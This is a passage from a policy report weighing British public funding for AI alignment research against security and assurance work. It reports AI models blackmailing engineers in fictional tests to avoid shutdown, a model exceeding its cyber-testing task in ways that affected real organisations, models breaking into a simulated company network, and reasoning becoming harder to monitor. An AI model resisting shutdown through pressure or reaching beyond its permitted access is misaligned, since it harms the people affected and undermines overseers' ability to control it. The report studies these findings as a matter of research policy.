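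Papers from the fund's projects had authors from a wider mix of disciplines than other UKRI papers. UKRI may have persuaded researchers to form new teams or selected existing ones. Madsen's *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice*, which covers 65,000 British and Danish grants, found that research from targeted schemes overlapped with research from grants on subjects that researchers chose themselves. One would expect this overlap if targeted schemes mostly select people already working on the theme.

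A better study would list every applicant to each call, including rejected ones, and collect all their papers from several years before and after it. For the Alignment Project, the 41 unsuccessful shortlisted teams would be a good comparison group for the 60 winners. If the funding itself changes what researchers study, the winners should shift towards alignment more than the 41. If applying causes the change, both groups should shift more than similar researchers who never applied. If AISI mainly selected people already working on alignment, neither group should shift much.

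The study would also need to measure ordinary change, because academics' subjects change even without funders' influence. For this reason, Brady, Traag and colleagues, in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, are comparing 100 targeted programmes in Switzerland, Norway and Denmark with 70 others. Their initial results suggest that publications closely follow the targeted themes, but those results alone do not show how many grant holders were already working on them.

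To detect relabelling, somebody would have to classify the papers by the question they answer, without seeing the grant's title or the call's wording. *Science under Threat?* similarly used a language model to judge what each paper was about, without telling the model which words the government had targeted. The effect on hiring would take longest to measure, because it depends on what the students and postdocs study after the grant ends. UKRI and AISI could start with the applicants' names, which they already hold.

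## Arguments about the right balance

Even if better data showed that grants had drawn British academics towards assurance and security, the funders could argue that this was the right direction. The strength of that argument depends on who else pays for alignment research, how likely that research is to succeed, and how well defences work without it. Most people who have written about these questions had AI companies in mind, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to UKRI, ARIA and AISI.

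### Will AI companies pay for alignment anyway?

Companies have a commercial reason to make their models behave as intended, since few customers would buy an agent that might sabotage their work. They can also test fixes on their own models before outsiders have access to them. On this view, public money for alignment mostly funds research that would happen anyway. This argument against British grants is a reconstruction, but companies do carry out such research.

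*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers blamed safety training that had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the tests gave the models tools and let them act. They tried several remedies, and Anthropic has applied the successful ones to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's safety measures for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

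AI is also making some of this research cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from an Anthropic model. Each one searched the literature, proposed a remedy, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and used the test scores to improve its next attempt. Across ten failures, including deception and flattery, the best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The human researchers had at most eight hours, so the result doesn't show what they could do with a two-year grant, but it weakens the case for paying academics to fix well-understood faults by hand.

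Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, suggested why companies might still do too little alignment research when he called it "a global public good" at the start of the Alignment Project, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. Economists use the term for something that everyone can use once somebody has paid for it. Suppose a method for checking AI systems' work would cost £10 million to develop and would save each of five companies £4 million. They would save £20 million in total, but none would spend £10 million to save £4 million, especially if it could wait for a competitor to publish the method. A government could pay, or the companies could pool their money.

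Companies may also lose patience with slow research. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but it now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had already turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems, as Neel Nanda and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

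One could conclude that governments should fund the research that companies have dropped, although neither team argues this. But Anthropic's researchers may have given up the work because it was going badly. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. If difficulty was the reason, a university group with less computing power and no access to the newest models would need some reason to expect better results. Lindsey's team still does some basic research, including work on how training carries over to new situations.

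Replication is a clearer gap. Kutasov and colleagues developed their methods with Anthropic's own models, tests and training systems, and they warn that other organisations may get different results. They consider replication at other companies essential. But Anthropic would gain little by paying to test its methods on a competitor's model, and the competitor might not publish the results. Academics could do some of this work on open models with grants of the size that AISI and UKRI already offer.

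How much alignment work companies will leave undone depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says he thinks Anthropic is in a good position if the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, calls most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Transformer reported that Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, said progress was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development".

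Even if Irving is right, British taxpayers don't necessarily have to make up the difference, because Coefficient Giving is now funding his new organisation on a scale that AISI has never matched. The case for public money is stronger where companies and philanthropists both have weak incentives to fund the work. Training doctoral students in alignment at British universities is one example, because companies can hire them later without having paid for the training, and the largest philanthropic grants go to organisations with their own staff.

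### Checkable results or uncertain research

A minister who spends £1 million testing whether AI models can hack company networks can show MPs the results within a year. The same sum spent on a theory of how models acquire goals may produce papers whose value nobody can judge for a decade. If funders cannot tell which theoretical projects have failed, they will keep paying for some of the failed ones. This argument for checkable work doesn't assume that theory is useless, and it is a reconstruction of reasons that funders usually leave unstated.

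Research can also improve faster when its results can be checked. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers that could learn from every attempt because a benchmark showed whether the remedy had worked. Chen and colleagues contrast this with scalable oversight, which has no such benchmark and where a person with faulty judgement might accept a wrong answer.

But an easily checked result can be misleading, and Kutasov and colleagues found a good example. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three temptations, which were to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. They then compared different kinds of extra training, measuring the amount in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

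| Extra training | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30m tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about ethics | About 30m tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85m tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | 3m tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the model in the last row did better on a separate, much broader audit. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios that resembled the test. Its blackmail rate fell to almost zero, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A funder that paid for a low score on the first test would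 have been satisfied with either method.

The advice examples are encouraging for alignment research because they changed behaviour in situations very different from the training. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, did the same in another experiment, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Seven months later, though, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

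The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods generalise much better than others, but they tested them mainly on small and medium-sized models from 2025. They admit that they don't fully understand why the best methods work and cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Lindsey's remark suggests that the question is still open for newer models. Together, the accounts support research into why training generalises, which is one of the theoretical subjects in AISI's alignment agenda. They support it more as a way to find out when existing methods will fail than as a reliable investment.

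Checkable results can also go out of date quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing AI hackers. OpenAI's models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, had expected it to last much longer. Once a model succeeds in every run, the test can show that a later model is faster or cheaper, but not that it can do harder tasks. A theorem lasts longer, although it may turn out to describe a kind of training that nobody uses any more.

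Testing itself raises research questions without obvious answers. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers are training and evaluating frontier models. A funder that wants reliable tests in 2030 may therefore have to pay now for research with uncertain results.

A fund can also be a reasonable bet even if each of its projects will probably fail. Suppose that each of 60 theoretical projects has a 2 per cent chance of producing something important, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

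1 − 0.98⁶⁰ = 0.70.

Now suppose that all 60 projects rely on a single assumption, such as that theorems about simplified training apply to real networks, and that the assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 4 per cent chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. The average chance per project is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one success falls to

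0.5 × (1 − 0.96⁶⁰) = 0.46.

The probabilities are invented, but the comparison is a reason for funders of risky research to mix theory, experiments and interpretability, as AISI did in the Alignment Project. It also shows why funding 60 versions of one promising idea would be a mistake.

A bigger problem for slow research is that its results may arrive too late. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, discusses the risks of using AI to automate AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

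If AI research is about to accelerate, a theory that takes ten years to develop may arrive too late to be useful. AI might produce the theory sooner, but people would then need a way to check it. Research on scalable oversight is meant to provide one, so it becomes more urgent as progress speeds up, even though it may not succeed. The same argument is weaker for a four-year PhD on an alignment problem that automated researchers can already measure and fix.

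### Defences that work whatever an AI wants

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes controlling an AI's motivations from controlling its options. Securing a server removes an option both from an AI used by a criminal and from an AI with harmful aims of its own, so defenders don't need to know which is attacking or wait for anyone to solve alignment. Ammann uses similar reasoning at ARIA, and this is probably the best argument for the funders' emphasis on security and resilience.

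Ministers add that they cannot control every model. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said that the open distribution of increasingly capable models makes it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". If British researchers discovered how to give a model good aims, a foreign criminal could still download a different model or remove the safety training from an open one. The government's October plans would be useful against such a criminal because they included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

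AISI's latest cyber test, whose results it published in December, makes this case more urgent. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody had deliberately planted a way into the simulated network, which had stronger security than an earlier one that a model first beat in April. Constantin gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
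|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in these tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

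The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, the fall in cost matters for public spending. Almost any criminal who can obtain a comparable model without safeguards could afford an attack that costs a few hundred dollars, even if nobody ever builds an AI with harmful aims of its own.

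The same test can support the opposite view. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices for cyber defence, and the models still got in. The defences most organisations use today would probably not stop a misaligned AI with similar abilities. ARIA's verified software might do better, since the test included no software of that kind, but it would protect only the parts of a network that a team had specified and verified.

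In another AISI test, the model caused harm without a criminal telling it to. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

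Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) examines this incident and three others in which the company's models gained access to real computer systems. It attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either better security or better alignment might therefore have prevented the harm. AISI chose the quicker remedy and no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This is good evidence that restricting a model's options can work immediately and cost little. But a company cannot use the same remedy if it wants an agent to book travel or repair software online.

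METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that present safety may not last. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, largely agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions.

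If METR is right, neither side can take much credit for the low risk, because the main protection is the models' limited capability. Something else will have to replace that protection as models become more capable. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Anthropic thinks this last case very unlikely, but it is the one in which understanding a model's motives would help most.

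Defences that depend on watching a model may also weaken as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is responding with tools that examine a model's internal activity and translate some of it into text. Some of Anthropic's monitors already use these tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A funder that wanted only to strengthen monitoring would therefore still have reason to pay for interpretability, which UKRI and AISI classify differently.

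A small calculation shows why the best mix of spending could change. Suppose an AI agent attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and defences stop 99 per cent of the attempts. The chance of harm in a given task is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. If a more capable agent can get past the defences half the time, the chance rises to

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. Alignment research that halved the number of attempts would now prevent 50 times as much harm as before. Better defences would become more valuable too, if anyone could still build them. Neither calculation includes human attackers, against whom alignment research does far less.

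Spending on security and resilience is therefore the better way to counter criminals using AI in the next few years. It is less dependable against the danger described in the AISI directors' letter to Burnham, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's control of it. A minister could reasonably fund the defences first because the need is immediate. Delaying alignment research until the defences had begun to fail would be harder to justify, because the research may take years and could not start quickly without trained people.

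### Present harms and practical assurance

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) is the closest thing to a published case for putting practical assurance first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity in November, want AISI to support Britain's AI assurance industry and to avoid roles in which it adds nothing unique, such as "becoming a research funder". AISI had already been funding outside research for two years. If AISI followed their advice strictly, Britain would lose the main organiser of its alignment grants.

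Their reason is that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff, but this applies equally to its grants for security and resilience. The concern about workload is fair, because the AISI researchers who judged and helped to develop the Alignment Project's proposals could otherwise have been testing models or studying alignment themselves. Another public body could run the grants, but it would need staff with enough expertise to judge the proposals.

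Cavanaugh and Camilleri also make an economic argument, citing government estimates that the British assurance industry supports 12,500 jobs and could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI could help by making Inspect, its open-source testing software, an industry standard and by setting the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that met them. A hospital that needed an outside assessment would have a list of suppliers to choose from, which alignment grants would not provide in the near future.

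This argument supports a bigger assurance industry but does not settle how much of the research money should go to assurance. If the industry grows as the government hopes, private customers will pay for much of the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also don't want AISI to give up research. They propose that it work with ARIA on ways to verify claims about AI and to identify and trace what agents do, and that it help set the priorities. Most of this research would count as assurance or security under the sorting rule.

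One weakness of relying on AISI's tests is that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. A foreign government can therefore interrupt assurance work at short notice. It has much less power to interrupt alignment research by a mathematician at Warwick who studies debate, or a student at Edinburgh who experiments on an open model she has already downloaded.

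This report reconstructs the argument that alignment funding takes money from people whom AI is already harming. Michael Birtwistle objected when ministers dropped bias from AISI's work, but he blamed the turn to national security, not alignment. The strongest version of the argument starts with people such as a defendant whom police suspect because of a faulty AI tool, or a patient who receives medical advice that an AI invented. Researchers can measure how often these harms occur and test whether remedies work. Alignment theory may instead address systems that nobody has built, and much of the benefit would go to companies that could fund the research themselves.

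The funding figures weaken this complaint. Alignment accounts for at most about a tenth of British public spending on the main safety programmes, so it is hard to argue that it has already taken most of the money. Responsible AI UK, whose largest projects address these harms, received at least twice as much British public money as the Alignment Project. A critic could still argue that an extra pound would do more good if spent on these harms.

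The two causes also overlap. Deception and flattery, two of the failures that Chen and colleagues studied, can harm people who use chatbots now. Research on getting models to admit uncertainty might help a patient this year and make a more capable model safer later. The overlap is much smaller for a proof about idealised debates, and a funder who cares only about present harms would be right to give that proof a low priority.

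In his speech, Narayan puts present harms first but does not criticise alignment research. He says the government's responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms", and mentions the ban on using AI to create intimate images without consent. He also says machines should, above all, leave human beings in charge. Laws can deal with such harms without using research money, but keeping people in charge of more capable AI may require knowledge that nobody yet has.

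Most published criticism of the Alignment Project has come from the opposite direction. DIGIT argued that the fund was far too small. City AM questioned its reliance on companies and cited unnamed critics who felt that the government's arrangements with those companies lacked enforcement power. Neither suggested spending the money on bias or practical assurance instead. The £415 million security package of October 2026 would also be a much larger source of money for bias research than the British share of the alignment fund.
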